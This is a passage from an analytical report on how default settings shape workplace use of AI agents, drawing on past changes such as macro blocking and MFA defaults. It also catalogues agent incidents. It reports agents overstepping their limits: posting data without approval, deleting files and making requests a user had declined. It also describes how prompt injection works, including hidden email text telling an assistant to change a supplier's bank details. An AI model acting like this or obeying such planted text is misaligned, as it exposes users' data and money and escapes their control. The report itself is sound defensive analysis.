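Even if the difference a default makes later disappears, the early months matter for agent failures because some of them can't be undone. A saver can make up for a slow start to a pension, but a firm can't take back emails that an agent sent to the wrong clients before anyone turned it off.

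### What administrators do

Most research on defaults concerns people choosing for themselves, whereas an administrator chooses for a whole firm. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) provides some of the best evidence on firms. It covers more than 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses in Switzerland whose electricity suppliers made renewable power the default for existing customers. Around 80% of each group stayed with it, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years.

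This suggests that firms aren't much better than households at resisting a default. But electricity works the same whatever its source, so a business that overlooked the change had little to worry about beyond the bill. An administrator has more reason to object to an agent that can read client files. The 80% also overstates the default's effect, because some of those businesses would have chosen renewable power anyway.

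Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, studied what administrators do with software settings. Their main data came from a commercial storage system, sold mostly to businesses, whose maker recorded its customers' settings every week between June 2012 and December 2013. The data covered many thousands of customers, including all users of one version.

That version had 412 settings. More than half of the customers had changed each of 25 settings (6%) from the default, and fewer than 1% had changed each of 223 (54%). Every customer had kept the default for 96 settings. An average release added about 14 settings and removed about two, so the total kept growing.

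Leaving a setting alone can be sensible if the default suits the firm, so these figures don't prove neglect. But in the storage system's support records, 94 of the 207 configuration errors for which the researchers knew the customer's settings (45%) arose because the customer had kept a default that needed changing. Hardly any of these errors involved settings that almost nobody changes. Customers call support when something goes wrong, so the 45% isn't an error rate for all defaults, but the records show that professional administrators do miss settings that matter to them.

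Xu and colleagues also found that customers were more likely to change settings with a visible effect, such as those that enable a function or a backup service, than settings that control the software's internal workings. An on/off switch for dots has a visible effect. Microsoft's setting for where OpenAI's models run is closer to an internal setting, since employees may see no difference when it changes. Administrators would probably leave that default in place more often.

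These data are more than a decade old and describe a storage system, not a cloud tenant. Customers had to configure the system when they installed it, whereas an AI feature can appear years after anyone last checked the settings. Storage systems also tend to have specialist administrators, whom small firms may lack, so a similar study of small firms might find even fewer changes. However, an AI agent gets far more publicity than a new storage setting, which might lead more administrators to change the default.

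Inattention may do more than the effort of switching to keep people on defaults. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid people to make Bing their default search engine for two days, and many kept it long afterwards. The researchers estimate that the effort of switching back was negligible but that about a third of users were persistently inattentive. An administrator who doesn't know that a setting exists can't weigh the effort of changing it, the vendor's advice or the loss to staff, so moving the setting to a more convenient page wouldn't help.

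### When two people have to act

A hypothetical example shows how the administrator's default and employees' choices combine. Its percentages are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any AI feature. In the example, 100 firms each have 200 staff, like the accountancy firm, and their vendor adds an agent that every employee has to set up individually.

Suppose 100 firms employ 200 people each. If an agent is on by default, 75% of the firms leave it on, and 40% of their staff set it up, then 6,000 people run it, or 30% of all 20,000 staff (0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30). If the agent is opt-in and only 30% of the firms switch it on, the same rate of setup gives 2,400 people, or 12% (0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12).

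In this example, the opt-in default cuts use by 60% because it reduces the number of firms from 75 to 30. The cut is still 60% if 10% or 90% of staff set up the agent instead of 40%, as long as the rate is the same under both defaults.

The effect would probably be different if a firm switched on an agent deliberately, because the firm would then have a reason to announce it, train people and ask managers to encourage its use. The table shows what happens if the firm does these things.

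| Situation | Firms with the agent on | Staff there who set it up | Share of all staff running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-on | 75% | 40% | 30% |
| Opt-in, no extra promotion | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Opt-in, firms promote the agent | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Opt-in, vendor persuades more firms, which also promote it | 50% | 60% | 30% |

With promotion inside the firms, the opt-in default reduces use by 9 points instead of 18. If the vendor also persuades half of all firms to switch the agent on, the reduction can disappear. Vendors would have good reason to try, because persuasion would be their main way to reach these customers under an opt-in default.

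The reduction could also be only nine points without any extra promotion. The 30 firms that would opt in are presumably the keenest, and they might promote the agent under either default. Suppose 70% of their staff set it up, compared with 20% in the 45 firms that leave it on without a decision. With the agent on by default, 6,000 people would still use it, 4,200 in the keen firms and 1,800 in the others. An opt-in default would remove only the 1,800. Its effect on use therefore depends on how many people run the agent in firms where nobody decided to have it.

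The assumed gap between the 75% of firms that would leave the agent on by default and the 30% that would opt in is larger than the average effect in the research. Starting from 30%, a default effect of *d* = 0.68 would leave the agent on in 63% of firms. If 40% of staff in those firms set it up, 25% of staff overall would run it. That share would be 16% with the 10-point gap that White and colleagues found without a time limit, and 14% with Maier and colleagues' effect of 0.12. Under opt-in it would be 12%, so the default could make a large difference or a barely noticeable one. The 80% of Swiss businesses that kept their default suggests that 75% isn't absurd, but the share that would opt in matters just as much and is harder to guess.

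The gap could also narrow over time. If a year later 60% of firms still had the default-on agent, and half of the firms offered the opt-in version had switched it on, 24% of staff would run the agent under the default-on setting and 20% under opt-in.

The example also treats every firm as the same size. A bank with 20,000 staff has as many potential users as these 100 firms combined. If large firms are more likely to opt in because they have people to assess new features, the 30% of firms that opt in could employ well over 30% of the workforce. An opt-in default would then reduce the share of firms with the agent by much more than the share of people who can run it.

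## What happened when earlier software defaults were changed?

Three earlier changes to software defaults had large effects, but the people they disadvantaged often found another way to get what they wanted. Microsoft blocked macros, small programs inside Office documents, in files from the internet. It also turned on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at sign-in, for firms that hadn't set it up. Apple made apps ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. None of these changes took away something most employees wanted, so switching off AI agents by default may lead more people to look for a substitute.

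| Change | Old default | New default | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro blocking, Microsoft, 2022 | Macros off, with a button in the document to enable them | Macros off in files from the internet, with no button | An employee, for one file; an administrator, for the firm |
| Security defaults, Microsoft, from 2019 | MFA off until an administrator set it up | MFA on | An administrator |
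| App Tracking Transparency, Apple, 2021 | Tracking allowed unless the user switched it off | No access to Apple's advertising identifier until the user agrees | The user, for each app |

### Blocking Office macros

Macros automate repeated tasks, such as reformatting a monthly report, but criminals also used them to install malicious software. An auditor who received what looked like a client's spreadsheet might click "Enable content" to see the figures, which would start the attacker's program. Under the new default, the auditor sees a warning without that button and has to tick "Unblock" in the file's properties to run the macro. This is easy only for someone who knows about the setting.

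Many firms could already have blocked macros in files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes an older policy, recommended by Microsoft, that also blocked them. But an administrator had to switch it on, and it isn't available in the version of the Office apps for smaller businesses. The new default also covered firms that had never considered the policy or couldn't use it.

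The main measurement comes from *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by Proofpoint, which sells email security. Among the attack campaigns that Proofpoint's researchers analysed by hand, the number with macros in attached documents fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using VBA macros, the main kind, fell from just under 70 to just over 21 in the same period, according to Dataconomy (2022). October doesn't seem to have been an unusual starting point. Cybersecurity Dive reports almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, or about 58 a month, and a fall from 58 to 21 is still 64%.

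However, most users didn't have the new default during Proofpoint's count. Microsoft announced it in February 2022, began releasing it in a preview version in April and brought it to the main version of Office on 27 July, after the count had ended. Firms on slower update schedules got it in October or the following January. Attackers therefore seem to have responded to the announcement, as Proofpoint had expected, though an earlier block on an older type of Excel macro may also have contributed. A few large criminal groups can also shift the totals by changing their habits.

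Later figures are better evidence that the block itself worked. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023) describes Proofpoint data, running to March 2023, that contained hardly any macro campaigns that year. IBM's security research group, X-Force, saw spam carrying documents with VBA macros fall 93% over a year.

Attackers soon found replacements for macros. As macro campaigns fell, campaigns that used Windows shortcuts or container files, which hold other files, rose by nearly 175%. Computer Weekly (2022) puts the increase at about 70 campaigns to close to 200. That is roughly 130 more, compared with a drop of roughly 50 in campaigns that used VBA macros. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, and a count of campaigns doesn't show how many people opened the files.

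Container files let attackers get around the macro block. Windows puts a label called Mark of the Web on files from the internet, and Office uses it to decide which macros to block. A downloaded container had the label, but the spreadsheet inside it didn't. Microsoft closed part of this gap in November 2022. By early 2023, attackers were making more use of PDFs and of web-page attachments with hidden programs inside. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six methods in one month.

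None of these sources measured whether fewer firms were infected. Repeatedly inventing new methods probably took attackers some effort, but Proofpoint inferred from how quickly they changed methods that many had the time and skill to cope. Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) reports widespread use of a technique that needs no macro and tricks people into running malicious code themselves.

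Microsoft paused its default block on macros in early July 2022 after some customers complained, as The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) reports, then resumed it later that month. A finance team that depended on macros in clients' workbooks had a good reason to object. But an employee could unblock a single file, and an administrator could exempt a trusted folder or publisher, so these teams had a legitimate way to keep working.

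### Turning on multi-factor authentication

Most malicious email attachments now aim to steal sign-in details, not install software. In Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), attempts to steal sign-in details made up 94–96% of attacks with a malicious payload between April and June. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is meant to make a stolen password less useful, because the attacker also needs a second proof of identity, such as approval on the employee's phone.

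Firms had been slow to adopt multi-factor authentication (MFA). According to Microsoft (2023), 0.7% of monthly users of its business sign-in system used MFA in 2017. Microsoft made MFA free for every customer in 2018, but the share rose to only 1.8% over the next year.

In October 2019 Microsoft introduced security defaults, a group of settings that includes multifactor authentication (MFA), for new tenants. More than 80% of new tenants left them on. MFA use rose above 25%, although Microsoft attributes part of this increase to changes in work during the pandemic. By November 2023 it was just over 37%, and security defaults accounted for more than half of that use.

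Microsoft began extending the settings to older tenants in 2022, and more than 94% kept them. But Microsoft had chosen tenants that were unlikely to object. It started with those that had never used security defaults or Conditional Access, a more detailed set of sign-in rules, and that weren't actively using older sign-in software (Weinert, 2022, *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*). Their administrators could accept the settings, postpone them for up to 14 days or refuse them.

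Early in the rollout of security defaults, Microsoft enabled them for more than 60,000 new tenants. Only a few hundred opted out, mostly to use Conditional Access instead, so turning off the defaults didn't necessarily mean rejecting MFA. Keeping them doesn't prove that a firm agreed with them either, because its administrator may never have looked at any security settings.

The effect on account break-ins is less certain. Microsoft reported in 2023 that almost seven million tenants with security defaults had 80% fewer break-ins than tenants without them. In 2022, Weinert gave the same figure for a comparison with all tenants, including some that had the defaults. Neither comparison shows how many break-ins the same firms would have had with the settings off.

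The two groups of firms differ in ways that could affect the result. Many of the older tenants that received security defaults are small, so they have fewer accounts to break into. If Microsoft counted compromises per tenant, these firms would look safer even without MFA, and Microsoft doesn't report adjusting for size. The comparison group also includes firms with stricter sign-in rules, which would make security defaults look less effective, and firms with old software that can't use MFA, which would make them look more effective.

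In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), all Microsoft employees, compared accounts instead of tenants. They used accounts that specialists had reviewed for suspicious activity between April and September 2022 to estimate the share of accounts overall that attackers had broken into. The rate was 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without it, a reduction of 99.22%. But MFA was not randomly assigned, and firms that use it may also train their staff better or close old accounts sooner, which would explain some of the difference.

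A second test in the same paper avoids much of this problem. It looked at 7,861 accounts that had MFA and whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attempts. Because the attackers already had the passwords, the result doesn't depend on comparing careful firms with careless ones. The test doesn't cover every type of attack, though. A tenant with security defaults may also get less protection, because the settings require ordinary employees to complete the second step only when Microsoft considers it necessary.

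Attackers have adapted here too. Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that criminals can rent, relays a victim's sign-in to the real site and captures access even when the victim completes the second step. Microsoft linked an average of 15.1 million messages a month to it in the second half of 2025. After Microsoft disrupted the service in March 2026, the number fell to 1.2 million by June. Meanwhile, malicious calls through Teams rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level.

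Employees, by contrast, could rarely avoid MFA. A payroll clerk who disliked the extra step usually had no other way to open her work mailbox, and an outside product couldn't provide one.

Microsoft eventually went further than changing a default and took the decision away from administrators for accounts that can do a lot of damage. In 2024 it announced that MFA would become compulsory for signing in to Azure, its cloud computing service. Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* describes how the requirement expanded in phases.

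### Asking before tracking

Apple gives each device an advertising identifier, which lets companies link a person's activity across apps. Before April 2021, apps could read it unless the user turned tracking off in the settings. Since then, each app has had to show a standard prompt, and it gets the identifier only if the user taps "Allow".

*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) uses records of billions of ads to measure the change. In the United States, the share of ad traffic on Apple devices that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. Advertisers paid 51% more to reach people they could track, so the researchers estimate that publishers lost 21% of their ad revenue from Apple users. Koschella runs an advertising technology company and so had an interest in the outcome, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

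The 18% tracking rate is lower than the share of people who agree when asked, because tracking also requires that the user is an adult, hasn't blocked all such requests and sees the prompt. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 90% of traffic comes from adults, 80% of them allow requests, apps ask 70% of those people and 36% of the people asked agree, the tracking rate is 18% (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.36), half the consent rate. Some of the fall in tracking under an opt-in system can therefore come from people who would have agreed but never saw the prompt.

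Consent has risen since the launch. PPC Land's *Adjust's 2026 mobile app report* (2026) puts the rate at 11–15% at first and 38% in the first quarter of 2026, based on data from Adjust, a company that measures advertising in apps. Different ways of counting may explain part of that rise, because Adjust (2025) found that consent rose only from 34.5% to 35% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025. AppsFlyer, a competitor, put consent at 50% in April 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Data* (2025). The average may depend heavily on which apps a company measures.

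Adjust suggests that better prompts and explanations helped, and an experiment supports the idea that presentation matters. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 American and British adults either the prompt Apple requires from other companies or the one it uses for its own personalised ads. Consent was 12.4 percentage points lower with the prompt for other companies. Both groups had to make a choice, so the difference came from how Apple asked.

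This has become a competition issue in Europe because Apple also sells advertising. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that Apple agreed in August to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording" from its prompt in Germany. Apps will also have more room to explain why they want the data. With iOS 27.2, apps in five EU countries may ask again a year after a refusal, according to *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026). Apple previously barred repeat requests.

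Many apps had other ways to track people. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) examined 1,759 British iPhone apps before and after the change. Apple blocked its identifier as promised, but the average number of tracking tools inside the apps stayed about the same. Many apps still collected details about the device that could help identify its owner, a method called fingerprinting. Some used these details to create a shared identifier, which broke Apple's rules.

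Developers kept making apps for Apple's devices after the company introduced App Tracking Transparency. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, compared Apple's App Store with Google's over 18 months. The number of new apps dropped sharply after the change but recovered within weeks, and developers shifted slightly from advertising tools towards payment tools. The researchers acknowledge that other kinds of tracking may have replaced some of what apps lost, so the recovery doesn't prove that tracking decreased.

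The prompt makes people choose, which helps distinguish inertia from preference. If about 60% refuse tracking when asked, many of the people apps tracked under the old default probably hadn't wanted it, although the prompt's discouraging wording will have caused some of the refusals. Allcott and colleagues found inattention among Bing users, which also suggests that people may keep a default without preferring it. Likewise, a firm that leaves an AI agent on may not want it.

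### What carries over to AI agents

Changing a default affected far more firms than advice or a lower price did. Microsoft had recommended blocking macros for years, but attackers kept using them, and making MFA free raised its use by about one percentage point. In firms where nobody has made a decision about agents, changing the default will probably do much more to keep them off than publishing guidance for administrators.

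The three changes aren't equally good comparisons, though. An opt-in mandate would resemble macro blocking and Apple's prompt, because both restricted something that had been easier to use. Security defaults are more like OpenAI's rollout of dots, which also switched something on. That 80% of new tenants kept security defaults suggests many firms will leave an agent on too, but administrators have more reason to turn off an agent that can email clients than a setting that protects their accounts.

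The biggest difference with agents is that employees themselves may want to get round the default. In the earlier cases, criminals looked for alternatives to macros and advertisers for alternatives to Apple's identifier, but ordinary users mostly had no reason to help them. A payroll clerk who can't open a macro in a stranger's invoice has usually lost nothing. If her firm turns off dots, she still has a mailbox full of questions and can set up Muse instead.

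That makes greater substitution likely, but none of these cases measured it. Employees are also less determined than criminals, whose income depends on finding another method. If an approved agent is off, many employees will keep sorting their own mail. The macro figures show that people can switch quickly, but not how many employees would.

Apple could enforce its rule for the advertising identifier because it controlled access to the identifier, but it had much less control over fingerprinting. Similarly, firms can refuse to grant permissions to agents, but they have little control over personal accounts and home-made agents.

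All three changes also left the main product working, so people could still open spreadsheets, read email and use apps. Turning an agent off altogether would remove everything it does. The closest equivalent to macro blocking would be to let the agent sort mail and draft replies but stop it from sending anything without approval, unless someone deliberately lifted the restriction. The clerk would keep much of what she wanted, so she would have less reason to use an unapproved agent.

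Vendors would also keep asking for consent. App makers got better at asking for permission to track, and in five EU countries they are gaining the right to ask again. AI vendors could likewise improve and repeat their requests to administrators, and Microsoft's planned request button for Copilot Cowork would help them. If a mandate set only the initial default, its effect could shrink as vendors improved their requests.

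When Microsoft introduced automatic Conditional Access policies for sign-in security in 2023, it gave administrators 90 days to change or refuse them, which is a better model for notice than the two weeks given for dots. During that time the policies ran in "report-only mode", which recorded what they would have done without enforcing anything. A similar trial for an agent could record the emails it would have sent, so that the accountancy firm's partners could read them before deciding whether to let it send any.

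## Which agent failures have firms suffered, and how did those agents get in?

Most of the documented failures are leaks, in which an agent or the product around it exposed information to the wrong people. In most of these cases, someone had connected the agent or built something with it, and in one, the firm had developed the agent itself. Researchers have shown how attackers could take over an agent or mislead an assistant, but few public reports name a firm that lost anything this way. Surveys suggest AI-related incidents are common, but there are no data on whether unapproved agents fail more often per user than approved ones.

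### Agents that make mistakes

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a "CFO" agent to send him a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. According to Heaton, the agent had read-only access, and Mac wanted nobody else to see its reports. It was supposed to post them in "My Personal Exec Team", a chat he had set up with his agents. On its first monthly run, it instead posted the report in "Exec-team", a channel in his company's Slack. The report showed his bank balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month. His head of product assumed he had meant to post the company's balance.

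The read-only permission kept the agent from moving any money. But Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them could use the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that they shared one cloud computer. Reading bank accounts and posting in Slack were each reasonable to allow, but together they made it possible for an agent to post his financial data where his coworkers could see it. A consent screen that covers one app at a time wouldn't show the risk of combining them.

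The leak harmed Mac's privacy but not his company's data, and he responded by disconnecting everything, including his calendars and payments. Heaton points out that an agent could make the same mistake in reverse, carrying information from a work mailbox into a personal channel. If the payroll clerk's agent did that with a salary list, the firm would have a breach to report.

Meta had a more serious failure with an agent tool it had built itself. The Information reports that a software engineer used the tool to analyse a technical question a colleague had asked on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, which led to sensitive company and user data being exposed to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled", which leaves unclear whether anyone looked at the data.

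The firm had approved the tool, so approval alone doesn't prevent this kind of failure. A working confirmation step before the agent posted might have prevented it, if the engineer had read the answer carefully.

Summer Yue, a Meta employee, said an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Meta designed its own agent, Muse, with a separate system called Sentinel that allows each action, blocks it or asks the user. Sentinel doesn't always ask, because Meta's executives worry that people who have to approve every small action will start approving without thinking.

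### Assistants that follow an attacker's instructions

A language model receives both its user's request and the material it is working on as text, and it can't reliably identify which instructions it should follow. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts an instruction in an email, file or web page, and the AI system treats it as a command.

Heaton describes phishing emails containing text that a person can't see but an assistant can read. In one example, the text told an assistant summarising the email to add a fake priority task of changing a supplier's bank details. If the assistant only writes summaries, someone at the accountancy firm would still have to believe the task was real and make the change. An agent with access to the payment system might make the change itself. These emails show that attackers are trying the method, but Heaton doesn't identify a firm that lost money to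 it.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. An email could contain instructions that led Copilot to leak information its user had access to. It is best known as a demonstration by researchers rather than an attack with known victims.

TechRadar's *Slack AI could be tricked into leaking login details and more* describes an older case, a flaw in the assistant built into Slack. If an employee downloaded a PDF with instructions hidden in white text and then uploaded it to Slack, the assistant could follow those instructions. Salesforce, which owns Slack, said the attacker would already need an account in the same workspace. As often happens in such cases, the company released a fix and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

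That is mildly reassuring, but a vendor can find only what its records show, and those records may look much the same whether an assistant looks up a file for an attacker or an employee.

Some firms say they have been victims of prompt injection. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach through an AI model or application, and 17% of that group reported prompt injection, which is about 13 organisations, or 2% of the sample. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from prompt injection at $5.89 million. IBM doesn't name the organisations, and the average probably comes from only a couple of dozen of them. It is also unclear how many of the attacks involved an assistant for employees rather than, say, a chatbot for customers.

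### Features that show data to the wrong people

An AI feature can work as its maker intended and still show information to people the user didn't mean to share it with. This happened in 2025, when shared conversations from several chatbots appeared in Google's search results. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI called its version a short-lived experiment and admitted that it had made accidental sharing too easy. Grok's share button gave no warning that a chat could become public. Meta's AI app published shared chats to a public feed, and many users didn't realise this.

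Grok Build, a coding agent that makes apps from plain-language requests, had a larger leak this November. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reports that sensitive data leaked from thousands of users, including SpaceXSI, which makes Grok Build. *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026) describes tens of thousands of exposed apps, probably from the same leak.

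Dent calls the cause a flaw, while Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, blames default options. The difference matters because a vendor repairs faulty code for everyone, whereas a bad default keeps exposing new users until the vendor changes it or each of them notices. If the junior auditor had used such a tool to build the invoice program, the auditor would have chosen to build it, but the vendor's default could have exposed the ledger to strangers.

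xAI's Grok Bot is harder to classify. In the NewCore test described earlier, in which two bots made 31 requests while nobody was talking to them, one employee had turned down the bot's offer of a morning check-in four times. The requests came anyway. xAI said that these background check-ins were a built-in feature, not a fault, and on 12 November it added a setting that lets an administrator turn them off. The feature is on by default. No data was exposed, because nobody approved the requests.

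Firms may worry more about leaks between colleagues. If somebody once gave all staff access to the salary folder, an assistant such as Copilot may show a trainee what the partners earn. One of the Australian infrastructure leaders raised a similar concern about pay. There is little public evidence of such cases, which isn't surprising, because the trainee has permission to open the file, no outsider is involved, and the firm has good reason to correct the folder's settings quietly.

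### Flaws in the vendor's product

The flaw in Muse's Mac app, disclosed in September, is a vulnerability with no known victim. According to Columbus, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software already running on the Mac could change an undocumented setting and redirect Muse's dictation traffic to an attacker. The attacker could then capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle also used a compromised Muse session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

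Meta removed the setting within a day. It stressed that an attacker couldn't exploit the flaw remotely, but Wardle replied that an attacker could get the necessary foothold by tricking a user into pasting in a command. A Mac with malicious software on it is already compromised, but an agent adds a way to get from that machine to everything else its owner has connected.

The exposure of Muse chats in October affected workplaces. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reports that the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 links to shared pages and opened a few hundred. Most were mundane, but one was a calendar showing a year of holiday dates for dozens of employees at an American workplace, and another held a job candidate's notes for a confidential call about a post at an AI lab.

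Shared links usually rely on a random code that nobody can guess. Muse's links had one too, but it was in a part of the web address that commercial services record whenever someone opens a page. Anyone could search those records and find the complete address, which began with the title of the conversation. Users had agreed that anyone with the link could read the page, but they had no reason to expect that strangers could look up the link.

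Claroc reported the problem on 8 October, and Meta paused sharing. Claroc found no evidence that anyone had misused the pages. The harm so far is therefore a loss of confidentiality, though a fraudster could exploit a list of which managers are away and when.

### Incidents and demonstrations

The table separates the cases in which people's information was actually exposed from those in which researchers showed what an attacker could do.

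| Case | Kind of failure | How the AI got in | Harm established | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Mac's finance agent | Agent's mistake | Connected by the chief executive | Colleagues could see his personal finances | Incident |
| Meta's internal agent | Agent's mistake | Developed by the firm for its own staff | Unauthorised employees could reach company and user data | Incident |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompt injection | Bought under a licence | No known victims | Demonstration |
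| Slack's assistant (2024) | Prompt injection | Embedded in software the firm already used | None known; Salesforce found no unauthorised access | Demonstration |
| Grok Build | Data shown to the wrong people | Apps built by users | Sensitive data leaked from thousands of users | Incident |
| Muse's Mac app | Vendor's flaw | Installed by the user | None known | Demonstration |
| Muse's shared chats | Vendor's flaw | Used without the firm's involvement | Staff calendar and other private pages open to strangers; no known misuse | Incident |

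Employees connected or built the tools involved in three of the four incidents, and in the fourth, Meta deliberately gave its staff the agent. None of the incidents clearly came from a feature that a vendor had switched on in software the firm already used. On this evidence, vendor activation looks like the least harmful way for an agent to enter a firm.

Seven cases are far too few to rank the routes, and they aren't a fair sample. Mac's case is public because he chose to talk about it. Security companies look for flaws in widely discussed products such as Muse, and a researcher can test a consumer app without a corporate tenant. A mistake by an embedded agent at a 200-person accountancy firm would probably never reach a journalist.

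Default-on agents are also very new. Dots have been available by default at large organisations only since 18 November, and breaches can take months to discover. In IBM's latest study, organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach.

### How often firms report incidents

Okta found that 58% of the executives it surveyed reported an AI-related security issue or close call at their organisation in the previous 12 months. Okta presents this as evidence that AI risk has become a real security issue for more than half of organisations, although the figure includes close calls. An employee who nearly pasted a client list into a chatbot would count the same as a leak of that list. A fake video call from a criminal might also count, even if the firm used no AI itself. Okta doesn't report how many of the 58% had suffered any harm.

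A survey by Kiteworks, which sells data security software, found that 65% of organisations had discovered employees using unapproved AI tools with sensitive company data, according to Human Resources Director. Of those organisations, 31% found personal or HR data in the tools, which is about 20% of the whole sample (0.65 × 0.31). This survey has a similar weakness to the previous one, because it is evidence of risky use but doesn't show how often the data reached the wrong people.

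IBM (2026) sponsored an annual study of more serious events, covering 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), 43% of them reported a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% in the previous study.

The 43% applies only to organisations that had already suffered a breach, because the study included no others. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a share of security incidents, but the 2025 report's question asked whether the organisation had experienced an incident involving shadow AI. If the 2026 question was the same, the 43% may include organisations whose main breach had another cause, so it doesn't show how many breaches shadow AI caused. Emerging Europe adds that 49% of the shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise, which would be about 21% of the breached organisations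 (0.43 × 0.49).

Some of the rise from 20% is probably real, since far more people now use AI at work. But IBM draws a different sample each year, so part of the rise could reflect which organisations took part. Better detection seems less likely to explain it, because the share of organisations that regularly audited for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%.

The study contains little about agents in particular. Its definition of shadow AI includes chatbots, and it ended before Meta launched Muse. It probably also misses small leaks, since the 2025 edition covered only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records. Mac's bank report and the holiday calendar would both have fallen far below that minimum.

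### Shadow AI and the cost of a breach

Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million in the 2026 study, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. In the 2025 report, breach costs averaged $4.74 million for organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million for those with little or none. IBM calls the $670,000 difference an "added cost", which suggests that a firm could save that much by eliminating its shadow AI.

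The data can't show that shadow AI makes breaches more expensive, because organisations with a lot of it may differ in other ways that raise the cost, such as location. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the average American breach at $11.5 million, and American workers were the most likely in Okta's survey to use unapproved AI, at 67%.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 11% of the organisations in the 2026 study were American, as in 2025. The others must then have had an average cost of about $4.19 million to produce the overall average. Suppose also that shadow AI added nothing to the cost of any breach. Finally, suppose 67% of the American organisations and 40% of the others had a shadow AI incident, which gives the reported 43% overall.

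| Location | Share of organisations | Share with a shadow AI incident | Average cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 67% | $11.5 million |
| Elsewhere | 89% | 40% | $4.19 million |

The average cost for organisations with a shadow AI incident would then be:

(0.11 × 0.67 × 11.5 + 0.89 × 0.40 × 4.19) ÷ 0.43 = $5.44 million

That is slightly more than the $5.39 million IBM reports, even though shadow AI has no effect in this example. The whole gap could therefore arise without shadow AI adding any cost. The example doesn't prove that location explains the difference, because Okta's 67% refers to workers who had used an unapproved tool, not organisations that had an incident, and the 40% is just the figure needed to reach the right total.

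A shortage of security staff could have a similar effect. In the 2025 report, breaches cost organisations with a severe shortage an average of $5.22 million, compared with $3.65 million for the others. A firm with too few security staff is likely to be slow to approve new tools and to spot intruders, so it could have both more shadow AI and costlier breaches.

The 2025 report also separately estimated the cost associated with each of 30 factors. Shadow AI was associated with an extra $200,000, but the adoption of AI tools in general with an extra $194,000. The extra cost may therefore have little to do with whether anyone had approved the tools.

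Cause and effect could even run the other way. An expensive breach usually brings a long investigation, in which investigators will find unapproved tools that a quick check would have missed.

Shadow AI probably makes some breaches worse. Investigators can't easily get records from an employee's personal account, and in 2025 breaches involving shadow AI took about a week longer than average to identify and contain. But IBM's method can't show how much shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach. A better study would compare organisations of similar size in the same country and industry, and measure their shadow AI before the breach.

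### Do unapproved agents fail more often?

No published data compare how often approved and unapproved agents fail per user. IBM's figures come closest. In its 2025 study, 20% of breached organisations had an incident involving unapproved ("shadow") AI, and 13% had one involving what IBM calls sanctioned AI. In 2026, the figures were 43% and 21%.

Calculating a rate per user requires the number of people who used each kind of tool, which IBM doesn't report. If twice as many people used unapproved tools as approved ones, the two rates would be about equal. If half as many did, the rate for unapproved tools would be about four times as high. The categories also don't match well, because the figure for approved tools covers breaches of an AI model or application, while the figure for unapproved tools covers any security incident that involved them. Both figures count organisations, so a firm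 with 50 incidents counts the same as a firm with one.

In 2025, breaches in which attackers targeted the organisation's AI cost $4.46 million on average, against $4.63 million for those involving shadow AI. This 4% difference doesn't establish which kind of breach is worse, and the sample leaves out small failures.

Either result is plausible. An administrator can limit what an approved agent reaches and turn it off when it misbehaves. But firms tend to give approved agents wider access, as Meta's incident suggests, whereas the payroll clerk's own agent can reach only what she can. Her agent may do less damage even if it fails more often.

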